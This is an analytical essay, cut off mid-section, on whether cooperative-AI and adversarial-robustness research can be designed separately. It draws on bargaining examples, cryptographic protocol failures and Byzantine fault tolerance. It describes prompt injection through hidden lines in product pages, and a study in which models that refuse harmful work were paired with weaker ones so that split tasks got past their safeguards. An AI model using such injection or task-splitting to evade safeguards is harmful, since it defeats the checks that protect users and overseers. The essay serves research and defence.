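# Risks of dividing AI safety research into cooperative and adversarial halves

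## Cooperative and adversarial research on AI agents, and how the work is divided

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act for someone, for example by sending messages, spending money or changing files. Two lines of research deal with what happens when such agents interact with other parties. Cooperative AI is research on AI agents that achieve good joint outcomes with people and other agents. Researchers on adversarial robustness study how well a system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail.

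Cooperation and robustness researchers make different assumptions about the parties an agent deals with. Cooperation researchers often assume good faith, meaning that participants follow the rules and report honestly. They sometimes state this assumption and sometimes leave it implicit in the design. Robustness researchers start from a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Anyone who builds agents then has to decide whether cooperation researchers can leave attackers to robustness researchers, or whether attackers change what a good cooperative agent is.

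Suppose an assistant is buying a second-hand washing machine for its owner, and the dealer has its own agent to handle sales. The owner would pay up to £400 and does not mind which day the machine comes. The dealer breaks even at £320 with delivery on Thursday, but at £290 on Saturday, when a van is going to that street anyway. If the agents tell each other their limits and split the difference, they find the Saturday delivery and settle on £345, which leaves each side £55 better off. If nobody mentions the van, the same rule gives £360 for Thursday and a gain of £40 each. A typical problem in Cooperative AI is how agents can find the Saturday deal and agree on it.

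If the dealer's agent lies and claims to break even at £398, the rule gives a price of £399, and the dealer takes £109 of the £110 that the deal creates. The assistant has high exploitability, which is how much another party can gain at an agent's expense by playing against its known behaviour. It is exploitable because of the same openness that let it find the van. A dealer could also skip the bargaining and hide a line in the product page that tells any software reading it to accept the listed price. This is prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. An owner who worries about such dealers could tell the assistant to reveal nothing and read nothing, but would then usually miss the Saturday van.

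### Three versions of the separability claim

A problem is separable when people can solve two parts of it independently and combine the solutions without loss. The idea has three versions when applied to agents, and evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others.

The design-first claim is that researchers can work out good cooperative behaviour under the good-faith assumption, and that this behaviour will still be right when attackers are present. In the example, researchers would still build on the rule that agents tell each other their limits and split the difference.

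The retrofit claim is that engineers can add protections to a system after it has been designed and adopted without changing how its agents cooperate. If so, a marketplace could introduce identity checks and deposits after a year of trading, and honest dealers would keep making the same deals.

According to the outside-safeguard claim, the agent itself doesn't need to change. An outside safeguard, such as a detector or filter, protects a model without changing it. Here it might be a filter that scans the dealer's pages and messages and deletes hidden instructions before they reach the assistant. Such a filter could detect instructions hidden in the product page, but it would miss the £398 figure, which looks like any honest figure.

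Let *b* be the agent's behaviour, *d* the protections (0 for none), and *q* the share of partners who attack. Let V(*b*, *d*, *q*) be the honest parties' total expected gain. Researchers who assume good faith look for the behaviour *b\** that maximises V(*b*, 0, 0).

- Design-first: *b\** is still the best behaviour, or close to it, when *q* is above zero and someone has chosen *d* well.
- Retrofit: some *d* stops the attackers, and V(*b\**, *d*, 0) is about as large as V(*b\**, 0, 0), so honest partners lose almost nothing by it.
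- Outside safeguard: some *d* that acts only on what enters and leaves the model brings V(*b\**, *d*, *q*) close to the best that any pair of *b* and *d* could reach.

If the outside-safeguard claim is true, so is the design-first claim, because no other behaviour could do much better than *b\**. But the design-first claim could be true without the outside-safeguard claim, because the cooperative rule might be right while the model that carries it out still needs retraining to resist injected instructions. The retrofit claim follows from neither, because a filter can be the best option available and still lose honest dealers some sales.

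### How far the work is divided in practice

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the agenda of the cooperative field. It defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The agenda covers four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. The paper also recommends adding cooperation to four existing strands of work on beneficial AI, which are safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness. It therefore lists cooperation and robustness side by side, as separate research programmes.

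Dafoe and colleagues do consider bad actors. They treat the incentive to deceive as the basic difficulty of communication between parties whose interests partly conflict, and they discuss reputation systems, cryptography and mechanism design, which is the study of rules under which honest reporting serves each participant's own interest. They also doubt one kind of separation. Competition between groups may be a good way to teach agents to cooperate, they write, but it may then be hard to train cooperative skill without also training skill at coercion. Still, the dishonest party in these discussions is mostly a player who misreports its own interests, like the dealer with the false £398. The dealer who plants instructions in the product page represents a later concern. The term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, though Ted Fujimoto and Arthur Paul Pedersen had already criticised the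 agenda in 2021 for neglecting attacks on cooperative agents.

The agenda makes more sense as a reaction to the research of its time. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by whether the agents' interests agreed, conflicted or did some of each. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), around 10–15% of papers' multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the keywords are a rough proxy. The figures also don't measure research on adversarial robustness, because a chess opponent who keeps to the rules is not an attacker in the security sense. They do explain the wish to turn away from rivalry. But in a two-player game of pure conflict, an agent that plays its equilibrium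 strategy is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever the other side does. Equilibrium play in a bargaining game carries no such guarantee, so a designer who moves from pure conflict to bargaining needs another source of protection.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue for starting early, because cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms, protocols and institutions inherited from the past, and society could lock in poor ones as it deploys more AI systems. This is a good argument, and it also bears on the retrofit claim, though the agenda does not pursue this. If early conventions are hard to change, so is any assumption of good faith built into them.

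By 2025 the cooperative field included security research. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in the field, invites proposals under the heading *Multi-Agent Security* on weaknesses that groups of AI systems have and single systems lack, on combinations of systems that defeat the safeguards of each, and on how well cooperation survives attack, for instance when someone adds a few malicious agents to a group. The Foundation expects this area to overlap with its others. It is unlikely to fund projects with significant commercial value, because it thinks the private sector would develop them anyway. That is sensible for a funder with limited money, but one result is that commercial filters and detectors will tend to come from people who had no part in designing how the systems cooperate.

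The Foundation's large report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the best account of the division in early 2025. It lists multi-agent security as one of seven factors that can make groups of agents fail, along with others such as information asymmetries and network effects. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observe that most work on multi-agent systems had until recently dealt with either pure cooperation or pure competition, and that the vast majority of AI safety research had dealt with a single system. To their knowledge, developers ran security tests on the leading models only one at a time. The threat models for these tests included malicious human users, but not other AI agents or attacks on the exchanges between agents.

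Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that shows what such testing can miss. In 2024, Jones and colleagues paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. They split a malicious task so that the capable model received only the difficult, innocent-looking parts. When the goal was to generate vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. A safety test of either model alone would have been accurate for that model but would have missed the risk of combining them.

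Work that joins the two subjects has grown since. *Terrarium* (2025) is a test bed in which language-model agents with private data work towards a common goal while an attacker interferes. Because the agents share a goal, researchers can measure damage to coordination as a fall in a score instead of relying on anecdotes. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) separates threat models for cooperative systems from those for competitive ones, and warns that in cooperative systems "collaboration itself can become a liability", because agents pass on one another's errors and falsehoods. The security literature is now large enough to need its own surveys. *SoK* (2026) classifies attacks by the path they take between agents that serve different principals (the people or organisations they act for), a situation very close to the washing-machine case.

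Some work still separates cooperative from adversarial research. *RvB* (2026) describes cooperative frameworks for language-model agents as relying on a "fully trusted context", and the study of adversarial interactions as another branch of research. The paper proposes an adversarial method, so its description may be biased, but it matches what Hammond and colleagues found a year earlier.

Public funders have divided the work more sharply. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The US defence research agency DARPA meanwhile funded defences against attack through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. In February 2025 the National Science Foundation's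 grantees met other researchers at a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), assigns "Design for Safety" and "Attacks and Defenses" to separate working groups. Yet the chapter on design takes up the subject that the grantees' funding terms excluded. It opens with adversarial attacks on vision systems and with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and says that many methods for making systems robust assume narrow and artificial threat models.

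Other agendas classify the subject differently. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, groups multi-agent risks with the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda solely for AI security, includes the governance of agents "under adversarial pressure". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) covers security and reliability together in a chapter on how to develop systems. Research agendas have no agreed place for the question of how cooperative agents should behave when some of their partners are hostile.

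Nobody seems to have measured the split between cooperative and adversarial research through citations, co-authorship or surveys. The closest studies look at related divisions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed AI safety papers, and finds that adversarial attack and defence form one of four clusters, separate from a cluster about noise, outliers and generalisation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classes 95.4% of papers in those two fields as disengaged from the other field. These studies show that AI research can split into groups that barely read each other, but not that cooperation and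 robustness researchers have done so. Their subject matter overlaps in multi-agent work, which makes a gap of that size look unlikely.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and scored each area's promise by multiplying its importance by its tractability. Research on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. Applied security work was among eight areas that respondents thought highly important but hard to advance with two years and $10 million. The specialists rated each area separately, so the survey doesn't show whether they would want the same people to work on both.

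Almost nobody writes that cooperation researchers may ignore attackers, but in practice their experiments can leave attackers out. For example, when a team trains agents on a cooking game in which all players share one score, no saboteur can appear. The team has made no claim about saboteurs, but whoever later connects the finished agent to strangers is relying on the three separability claims, usually without noticing.

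### The case for dividing the work, and the case for joining it

The simplest argument for dividing the work is that it lets researchers specialise. To build an assistant that can find the Saturday delivery, designers need bargaining theory and good models of what other agents want. For it to spot the hidden line in the product page, they also need someone who will patiently try hundreds of malicious pages. Few people are good at both, and a researcher who has to work on every problem at once may not solve any of them.

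In his 1972 paper on decomposing systems into modules, the software engineer David Parnas gave a criterion for when such a division is sound. He compared two ways of splitting up a small indexing program. In one, each module handled a step of the processing. In the other, each module hid a design decision that was likely to change, such as how the program stores lines of text, and other modules could reach it only through a fixed interface. Changing the storage format meant changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. By Parnas's criterion, cooperation researchers may leave attackers to someone else if defenders can keep every decision about attackers behind an interface. An identity check might meet this condition, since the assistant needs to know only that the check succeeded. The decision whether to reveal the £400 limit looks harder to separate, because it involves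 both cooperation and attackers.

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the other argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within its parts and weak, but not negligible, between them. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Someone studying one room can therefore ignore the others over an hour, and over days needs only their average temperature. If cooperation and defence were related like this, cooperation researchers could treat attacks as a slowly changing background condition, such as a known rate of fraud, and ignore the details.

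In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) update the case for distinct fields. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Their division differs slightly from the one between cooperation and robustness, because their definition of safety includes problems that involve no other agent, such as a biased medical program. Both divisions, however, separate problems by whether anybody intends harm.

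Lin and colleagues' main illustration is a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from *m*, which Bob recomputes and compares. This catches accidents but doesn't stop Eve, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from *m* and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Accidents and attacks therefore call for different tools, and Lin and colleagues conclude that clear boundaries help researchers choose methods, funders allocate money and regulators write rules that fit the risk.

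The example also strongly supports the retrofit claim, because Alice's message stays the same and only the tag changes. But Eve is an outsider, and in a negotiation the party to worry about is often Alice. A message authentication code protects an honest exchange from third parties, but it doesn't prevent Alice from lying, since her false £398 would pass verification just as a true figure would.

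Lin and colleagues argue against the two fields working in isolation, and list ways that each can undermine or support the other. For example, a security failure that lets someone hijack a car can end in a crash. An AI system with an "overly trusting nature" has a safety flaw that makes it easier to manipulate by prompt injection. Fixing one kind of flaw can also create another, as when training a system against attacks reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The point about trust matters most here because cooperative agents are meant, in part, to be ready to trust.

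Qi and colleagues, who want risk management to cover both safety and security, accept most of the same distinctions. They describe safety work as mainly about preventing harm a system does to the world, and security work as mainly about protecting the system from malicious outsiders. They also see value in studying the two separately. They argue that a guardrail an attacker can break is a security failure worth studying, whether or not the advice today's models give once broken is dangerous in practice. A safety measure that fails against attackers may still reduce accidents, and finding out requires separate tests with and without an attacker.

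Qi and colleagues argue for joining safety and security partly because people use the word "safety" in different senses. Officials may use it in the narrower sense familiar from industries such as nuclear power, where safety and security engineers have long been separate professions. If academics ask those officials for "AI safety" rules and mean security too, protection against attackers can be left out unintentionally. Qi and colleagues also report that attackers easily bypassed the training meant to align language models with human values, and that filters on models' inputs and outputs were still vulnerable. Those observations from 2024 are evidence against relying on the external safeguards of that time, but they do not settle whether better ones would be enough.

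The more important part of their argument is about measurement. Accidents have fairly stable frequencies, so a large sample of past use gives a fair estimate of future accidents, but attackers adapt. Qi and colleagues argue that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker controls the route to it. Suppose a strange phrase in a product page makes an assistant overpay, and the phrase turns up by chance in one page in a million. An operator with a million honest purchases a day will see about one bad purchase a day and may reasonably ignore it. But a dealer who discovers the phrase can put it on every page, and the operator's records, though correct, give no estimate of that risk.

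Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both groups would keep two sets of methods, and both want somebody to look at the whole. Attackers are a more serious problem for the reasoning borrowed from Simon. Physics fixes the rate at which heat passes through the walls of his building, so an engineer can measure a weak connection once and then neglect it. But the connection between the cooperative and defensive halves of an agent may carry almost no trouble in ordinary use and a great deal once an attacker looks for weaknesses. To withstand attack, the boundary between the halves has to hold for every message an attacker might send across it. Measurements of typical traffic cannot establish that, though a proof sometimes can.

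## What cryptography and distributed computing have proved about combining separately designed parts

A cryptographic protocol is a fixed exchange of messages by which computers identify each other or protect what they send. Most protocols take only two to five messages, yet researchers keep finding errors in well-known ones years after publication. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham explained why by comparing two imaginary machines. Murphy's computer, named after Murphy's law, fails by accident. Satan's computer is a network under an opponent's control, and its answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Testing prepares a programmer for Murphy's computer but is much less useful against Satan's, for the reason Qi and colleagues gave about accidents and attackers.

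One of their examples comes from a large British bank, which wanted its cash machines to work at night while the mainframe was busy. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, and the cash machines held a key to check it. The encryption was adequate and the machines checked PINs correctly, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder put another customer's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and took the other customer's money. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to check every withdrawal online.

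Many of the frauds Anderson and Needham describe came from simpler mistakes. The bank's case is more relevant to separability, because each part worked and the thief exploited the lack of a link between them.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and the dishonest insider

The most famous protocol failure involved designers who had thought hard about attackers. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) assumed that an intruder could place a computer on every communication path and alter, copy, replay or invent messages. They admitted that this might seem extreme but considered it the only safe assumption.

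One of their protocols lets two parties confirm each other's identity with public-key encryption. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and a secret key, which it needs to read them. The full protocol has seven messages, but four only fetch public keys, so parties who already have each other's keys need just the other three. Here A is the assistant buying the washing machine, and B is its owner's bank. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B generate for this one conversation.

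1. A → B: {Na, A}, encrypted for B
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A
3. A → B: {Nb}, encrypted for B

When Na comes back in message 2, the assistant has evidence that it reached the bank, because only the bank could have read message 1. Message 3 gives the bank the same evidence about the assistant.

Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder who is also an ordinary user of the network, with keys of his own. Other users may contact him for perfectly good reasons. Suppose that the washing-machine dealer, D, is such a person, and that the assistant opens a conversation with him:

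1. A → D: {Na, A}, encrypted for D
2. D → B, posing as A: {Na, A}, encrypted for B
3. B → A, but D intercepts it: {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A
4. D → A: the bank's message, unchanged
5. A → D: {Nb}, encrypted for D
6. D → B, posing as A: {Nb}, encrypted for B

The dealer cannot read the bank's reply, so he forwards it to the assistant, which expects a message of that form from him. The assistant decrypts the reply and sends him Nb. The bank now mistakes the dealer for the assistant. In Lowe's own example, the intruder then orders a transfer of £1,000 to himself, quoting both nonces as proof of identity. Anderson and Needham compare the attack with John Conway's method for beating a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two at once and relaying the moves between them.

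Lowe's repair adds the bank's name to its reply, making it {B, Na, Nb}. The assistant then finds the bank's name in a message that should have come from the dealer, and stops. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) uses an automatic checker to show that the repaired protocol is secure in a small system, and then proves that this makes it secure in a system of any size.

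The flaw was an assumption that insiders would act in good faith. Anderson and Bond, in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, write that the inventors "only claimed to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders". They are discussing another protocol in the 1978 paper, which uses shared secret keys, but the public-key version has the same gap. It considers only an intruder who has access to the network but no account of his own. For an AI agent that deals with strangers, the dishonest insider is the ordinary case, since the assistant has to talk to the dealer to buy anything.

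Lowe's attack counts against the design-first claim, because the protocol was correct only as long as every insider was honest. The case is more encouraging for the retrofit claim, because the repair adds only a few bytes and changes nothing else for honest users. But the repair was easy only once somebody knew what to fix, and Needham and Schroeder had themselves warned that such protocols suffer from errors "unlikely to be detected in normal operation".

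### Three ways to combine encryption and authentication

The next example is closer to the division of labour in AI research, because specialists do design its two components separately. Encryption hides a message. A message authentication code, or MAC, is the keyed tag that lets Bob detect Eve's changes in the example from Lin and colleagues. Getting both secrecy and protection against tampering requires combining the two, and around 2000 the three most popular systems for secure connections each did so differently. SSL, which protected web traffic and later became TLS, computed the tag first and encrypted it along with the message. IPSec, which protects traffic between network addresses, encrypted first and computed the tag on the encrypted message. SSH, which people use to log in to distant computers, encrypted the message and sent it with a tag computed on the unencrypted message.

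Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, analyzed all three orders of combining encryption and authentication, giving a proof or a counterexample for each under several definitions of security. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, asked which orders keep a whole connection safe from an attacker who controls the network. Both papers assume that each component is secure on its own. The encryption must keep messages secret even from an attacker who can have chosen messages encrypted, and the authentication must prevent an attacker from forging a tag even after seeing tags for chosen messages.

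| Order | What the sender transmits | Used by | Secure for every sound pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate, then encrypt | Enc(message, MAC(message)) | SSL | No |
| Encrypt, then authenticate | Enc(message), MAC(Enc(message)) | IPSec | Yes |
| Encrypt and authenticate | Enc(message), MAC(message) | SSH | No |

SSH's order has an obvious weakness, because a tag can be impossible to forge and still reveal something about the message. The failure of SSL's order is more surprising, and Krawczyk demonstrates it with a cipher that is perfectly secret when used alone. The cipher first writes each bit of the message as two bits. A 0 becomes 00, a 1 becomes either 01 or 10, and the pair 11 counts as an error. The cipher then flips each encoded bit wherever a random string, as long as the encoded message, has a 1, so an eavesdropper sees only random bits.

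An attacker who can alter messages flips the first two bits in transit. If the first bit of the message was 0, the recipient decodes 11 and rejects the message. If it was 1, the flip turns 01 into 10 or 10 into 01. Both stand for 1, so the message is unchanged and its tag is still valid. The attacker therefore learns the bit by watching whether the recipient accepts the message, and can recover a password bit by bit if its owner sends it repeatedly. The MAC works as designed throughout, and Krawczyk remarks that in a sense it makes things worse, because applications tend to report a failed check in ways an attacker can observe.

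The attack fails with IPSec's order because the recipient checks the tag on the encrypted message before decrypting it. Any flipped bit leads to rejection, whatever the message was, so the attacker learns nothing from it. This is a strong example of separability in computing. One team can design the cipher and another the MAC, and each can later replace its component, without knowing how the other's works. But the specialists could work separately only because someone had defined what each component must withstand and then proved which way of joining them was safe.

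Such a proof can rely on an assumption that the real system doesn't meet. Krawczyk also proved in 2001 that SSL's order is safe with the two kinds of encryption that SSL used, and concluded that existing implementations were safe. Krawczyk (2014) wrote to an internet standards mailing list that the proofs were correct but the conclusion about SSL and TLS was wrong. One of the two kinds of encryption works on blocks of fixed length, so the sender must pad the last block. Krawczyk had assumed that the tag covered the padding, but TLS added the padding after computing the tag. This left the padding unprotected and recreated the flaw in his own counterexample.

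By then attackers had a practical method. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) describes how Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson found a new way to tell whether a recipient had accepted the padding of an altered message, even though the authentication check then failed. According to the researchers' page at Royal Holloway, they relied on a timing difference of a few hundred processor cycles, which they measured by timing error messages over the network and averaging out the noise.

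Gutmann (2014), in *Encrypt-then-MAC for Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)*, then specified a retrofit that let the two ends of a connection agree on the safer order. Honest users would have lost almost nothing by using it, so the retrofit claim holds in the sense defined earlier. But the option protects a connection only if both ends support it, and Cloudflare's *Padding oracles and the decline of CBC-mode ciphersuites* describes it as rarely implemented. The retrofit claim leaves out the work of persuading everyone to upgrade. TLS 1.3 removed the old construction from the standard in 2018.

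### How many machines it takes to agree

In distributed computing, we know exactly how much more it takes to protect a system against attackers than against accidents. Companies often keep copies of a service on several machines so that it survives if some of them fail. A machine that crashes stops, but one with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending different answers to different partners. Castro's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* lists software bugs, operator mistakes and malicious attacks as causes of Byzantine faults.

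Suppose a service runs on *n* machines, up to *f* of them may fail, and messages can take arbitrarily long. Nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one, so the service has to act once *n* − *f* machines have answered. It might act on different groups of *n* − *f* machines for two decisions, and those decisions must not conflict. Any two such groups share at least *n* − 2*f* machines.

- If machines only crash, one shared machine is enough, because it will report the earlier decision correctly. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least 1, which gives *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.
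- If faults are Byzantine, *f* of the shared machines may give false reports, and the groups need at least one more. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Tolerating one fault therefore takes three machines if the fault is a crash and four if it is Byzantine. Suppose three machines, X, Y and Z, record the delivery day for the washing machine and act when any two agree. If Y can only crash, then once X and Y have recorded Saturday, Z will receive Saturday from one of them. If Y has a Byzantine fault, it can agree on Saturday with X and on Thursday with Z. X and Z then each have the two votes they need, so the van is booked for one day and the owner expects it on the other. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because Y can sign both statements. With a fourth machine and a rule that three must agree, any two groups of three share two machines, at least one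 of which works correctly and will not confirm two different days.

Putting a filter around the three-machine version therefore can't make it safe. The service needs a fourth machine, and agreement has to require three votes instead of two. The number of partners that must agree depends on the threat model, even though it looks like a purely cooperative question.

A narrower threat model can further reduce the number of machines needed. Bessani, Lung and Verissimo use only 2*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, because they add a small trusted service. The service can, for example, number each outgoing message so that no machine can send two different messages under the same number. This works only if the attacker cannot corrupt the service, so they kept it simple enough to verify.

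Proofs of this kind establish that honest machines never contradict each other and that the service eventually answers, but they usually don't bound how long the answer takes. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) examined four existing systems that designers had built to handle Byzantine faults and tuned for the case in which nothing goes wrong. The figures below are in operations per second, and "NA" marks combinations with no measurement. The primary is the machine that puts requests in order, and a replica is any machine that holds a copy of the service.

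| System | Best case | Faulty client | Flood from clients | Faulty primary | Faulty replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 62,000 | 0 | crash | 1,000 | 250 |
| Q/U | 24,000 | 0 | crash | NA | 19,000 |
| HQ | 15,000 | NA | 4,500 | NA | crash |
| Zyzzyva | 65,000 | 0 | crash | crash | 0 |

These results from Clement and colleagues are damaging because the systems were built to survive misbehaviour. One faulty client, a customer's machine with no special privileges, stopped all three systems they tested against it. Zyzzyva was the fastest system in the best case but did no useful work in any of the other cases. Four systems are too few to establish that speed and resilience always conflict, and Q/U kept about four-fifths of its speed when a replica was faulty.

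Sometimes, though, the same design choice makes a system both fast and fragile. PBFT is fast partly because a client attaches a separate MAC for each machine instead of one slower digital signature that all of them can check. A dishonest client can send a valid MAC for the primary and invalid ones for the rest, so the machines disagree about whether the request is genuine. Clement and colleagues responded by building Aardvark, which gives up some peak speed to keep working under faults.

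*Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2009) also argues that a protocol can meet both standard criteria while faulty machines slow it so much that it is of little use in a hostile environment. In the notation introduced earlier, designers had found the *b\** that is best when *q* = 0 and proved that it avoids one kind of disaster when *q* is above zero, but they had not shown that it was still a good choice in that case.

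### A theorem that permits separate design

In 2001 Ran Canetti published *Universally Composable Security*, which contains the strongest general result in favour of designing parts separately. Canetti begins by imagining a trusted party who does a job perfectly, which cryptographers call an ideal functionality. For private messages, Alice gives her text to the trusted party, who tells the attacker how long it is and hands it to Bob when the attacker permits delivery. A real protocol has no trusted party, only encryption and messages over a network. It counts as secure under the following condition, stated informally:

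*For every attacker on the real protocol there is a corresponding attacker on the ideal one, such that no observer can tell which of the two is running.*

The observer in this definition chooses everyone's inputs, sees everyone's outputs and may exchange messages with the attacker at any time. It represents everything else that might be happening on the network, including other protocols and other copies of the same one. If even this observer sees no difference, an attacker can achieve no more against the real protocol than against the trusted party.

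Canetti's composition theorem follows from that definition. Suppose one team designs a large system assuming that a trusted party F exists, and another team builds a protocol that meets the condition for F. Engineers can then substitute the protocol wherever the system uses F without giving the attacker new powers. The two teams only need to work from the same description of F.

That description, however, already specifies what the attacker learns (the length of the message), what he controls (the time of delivery) and what happens if he takes over a participant (he reads its inputs and sends messages in its name). These details can't be added later. If F guaranteed instant delivery, no protocol on a real network could match it, because a real attacker can delay messages. The team that designs the large system therefore has to plan for late messages from the start. Canetti's theorem lets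 people divide the work only after they have agreed on a threat model, which is less than the design-first claim requires.

Canetti and Marc Fischlin also showed in the same year that two parties cannot achieve this level of security for a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, by exchanging messages alone. The two parties can achieve it if both have access to a random string that neither of them chose.

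For the washing machine, the ideal functionality would be a mediator who hears each side's limits in private and announces a day and a price. Cryptographers know how to replace such a mediator with a protocol, given some trusted setup. Specifying the mediator exactly also reveals two problems. After a deal at £345, a dealer whose own limit was £290 can double the price, subtract £290 and learn that the owner would have paid £400. The dealer can also lie and tell the mediator that his limit is £398. In Canetti's framework this isn't an attack, because a dishonest participant may choose any input. Cryptography can guarantee that the mediator applies the rule correctly, but it doesn't supply a rule that works well when people lie to the mediator.

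### What proofs can establish about AI agents

All these results rely on exact interfaces. A tag is valid or invalid, and three machines have voted or they haven't. Cryptographers define a forgery as a valid tag on a message that the key holder never tagged. AI agents exchange mostly natural language, and nobody has defined a safe sentence that precisely. The line "buyers should confirm at the listed price before noon" on a product page might be useful information or a prompt injection, depending on what the owner wants and how the assistant reacts.

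The closest parallel in the cryptographic literature is probably the security processor, a tamper-resistant device in which banks keep their keys. Anderson and Bond point out that a typical protocol exposes three to five messages to an attacker, while such a device may offer programs 30 to 500 functions. Functions that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. One function calculates a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a special key, and returns the PIN only in encrypted form. Another encrypts a communications key for a cash machine. The device did not distinguish between the keys these functions use, so a dishonest programmer could submit an account number as a communications key, ask for encryption under the PIN key and work out the PIN. Anderson and Bond call this the composition problem, in which two systems that are secure in isolation leak information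 when connected. An assistant that can read pages, send messages and make payments also gives an attacker many functions to combine.

A second attack on these devices shows how outside safeguards can fail. Some functions let the caller supply a table for turning the encrypted account number into the decimal digits of a PIN. A dishonest programmer could find a PIN in 15 to 25 calls by altering the table and watching how the output changed. Blocking suspicious tables, such as one that turns every digit into a 1, would not prevent this. Anderson and Bond observe that the attacker can instead use two normal-looking tables that differ slightly, with scarcely more work. A filter that examines an agent's incoming messages one at a time could fail in the same way, because messages that look harmless separately may be harmful in combination.

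Proofs are still useful for the parts of an agent's work that have an exact format. They can cover the identity of the dealer's agent, the integrity of its messages, and a spending limit, if an ordinary program outside the model refuses every payment above £400. That limit holds whatever the assistant has read, though the assistant could still pay £399 for a machine it might have bought for £345.

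Anderson and Needham's main advice was to be explicit, so that each message states its sender, recipient and purpose. Developers can follow it by labelling every text an agent reads with its source, and can use signatures to prove that the label is accurate. But signatures don't prove that the model will handle the text according to its label. The label and the text both enter the same trained network, and developers know how it responds mainly from testing.

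The Byzantine bounds also apply to AI assistants, but with a similar gap. Four assistants that vote on an exactly worded offer can tolerate one faulty member. This guarantee holds only if no more than one is faulty, and four copies of the same model may all follow the same hidden instruction on a product page, which would make all four faulty at once. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents can learn to work around a Byzantine partner.

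Counterexamples are easier to apply to AI safety than positive theorems. Krawczyk's cipher is enough to refute the general inference from secure parts to a secure whole, and loosening the exact definitions does not make that inference valid. So a developer who has tested an agent's cooperative skill and its injection filter separately still has to test them together. However, a counterexample doesn't show how often real combinations fail. Krawczyk built his cipher to fail in combination, and the flaw in TLS came from one particular decision about padding.

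## Game theory: why the best cooperative rule depends on how many partners cheat

A mediator can apply a bargaining rule perfectly, but somebody still has to choose the rule. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its standard model of trust between self-interested parties is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the assistant's owner lets out flats and buys a washing machine from the same dealer every month. Each month the dealer can send the machine he described or a worse one, and the assistant can pay in full or hold back money over an invented fault. Game theorists call honest dealing cooperation and cheating defection, and usually score a round like this:

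| | Dealer cooperates | Dealer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant cooperates | 3 each | Assistant 0, dealer 5 |
| Assistant defects | Assistant 5, dealer 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repetition can change this, because players can react to what their partner did before.

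### Tit for tat and the cost of mistakes

An assistant that always cooperates is fully exploitable. A dealer who knows its rule can defect every month and score 5 to its 0.

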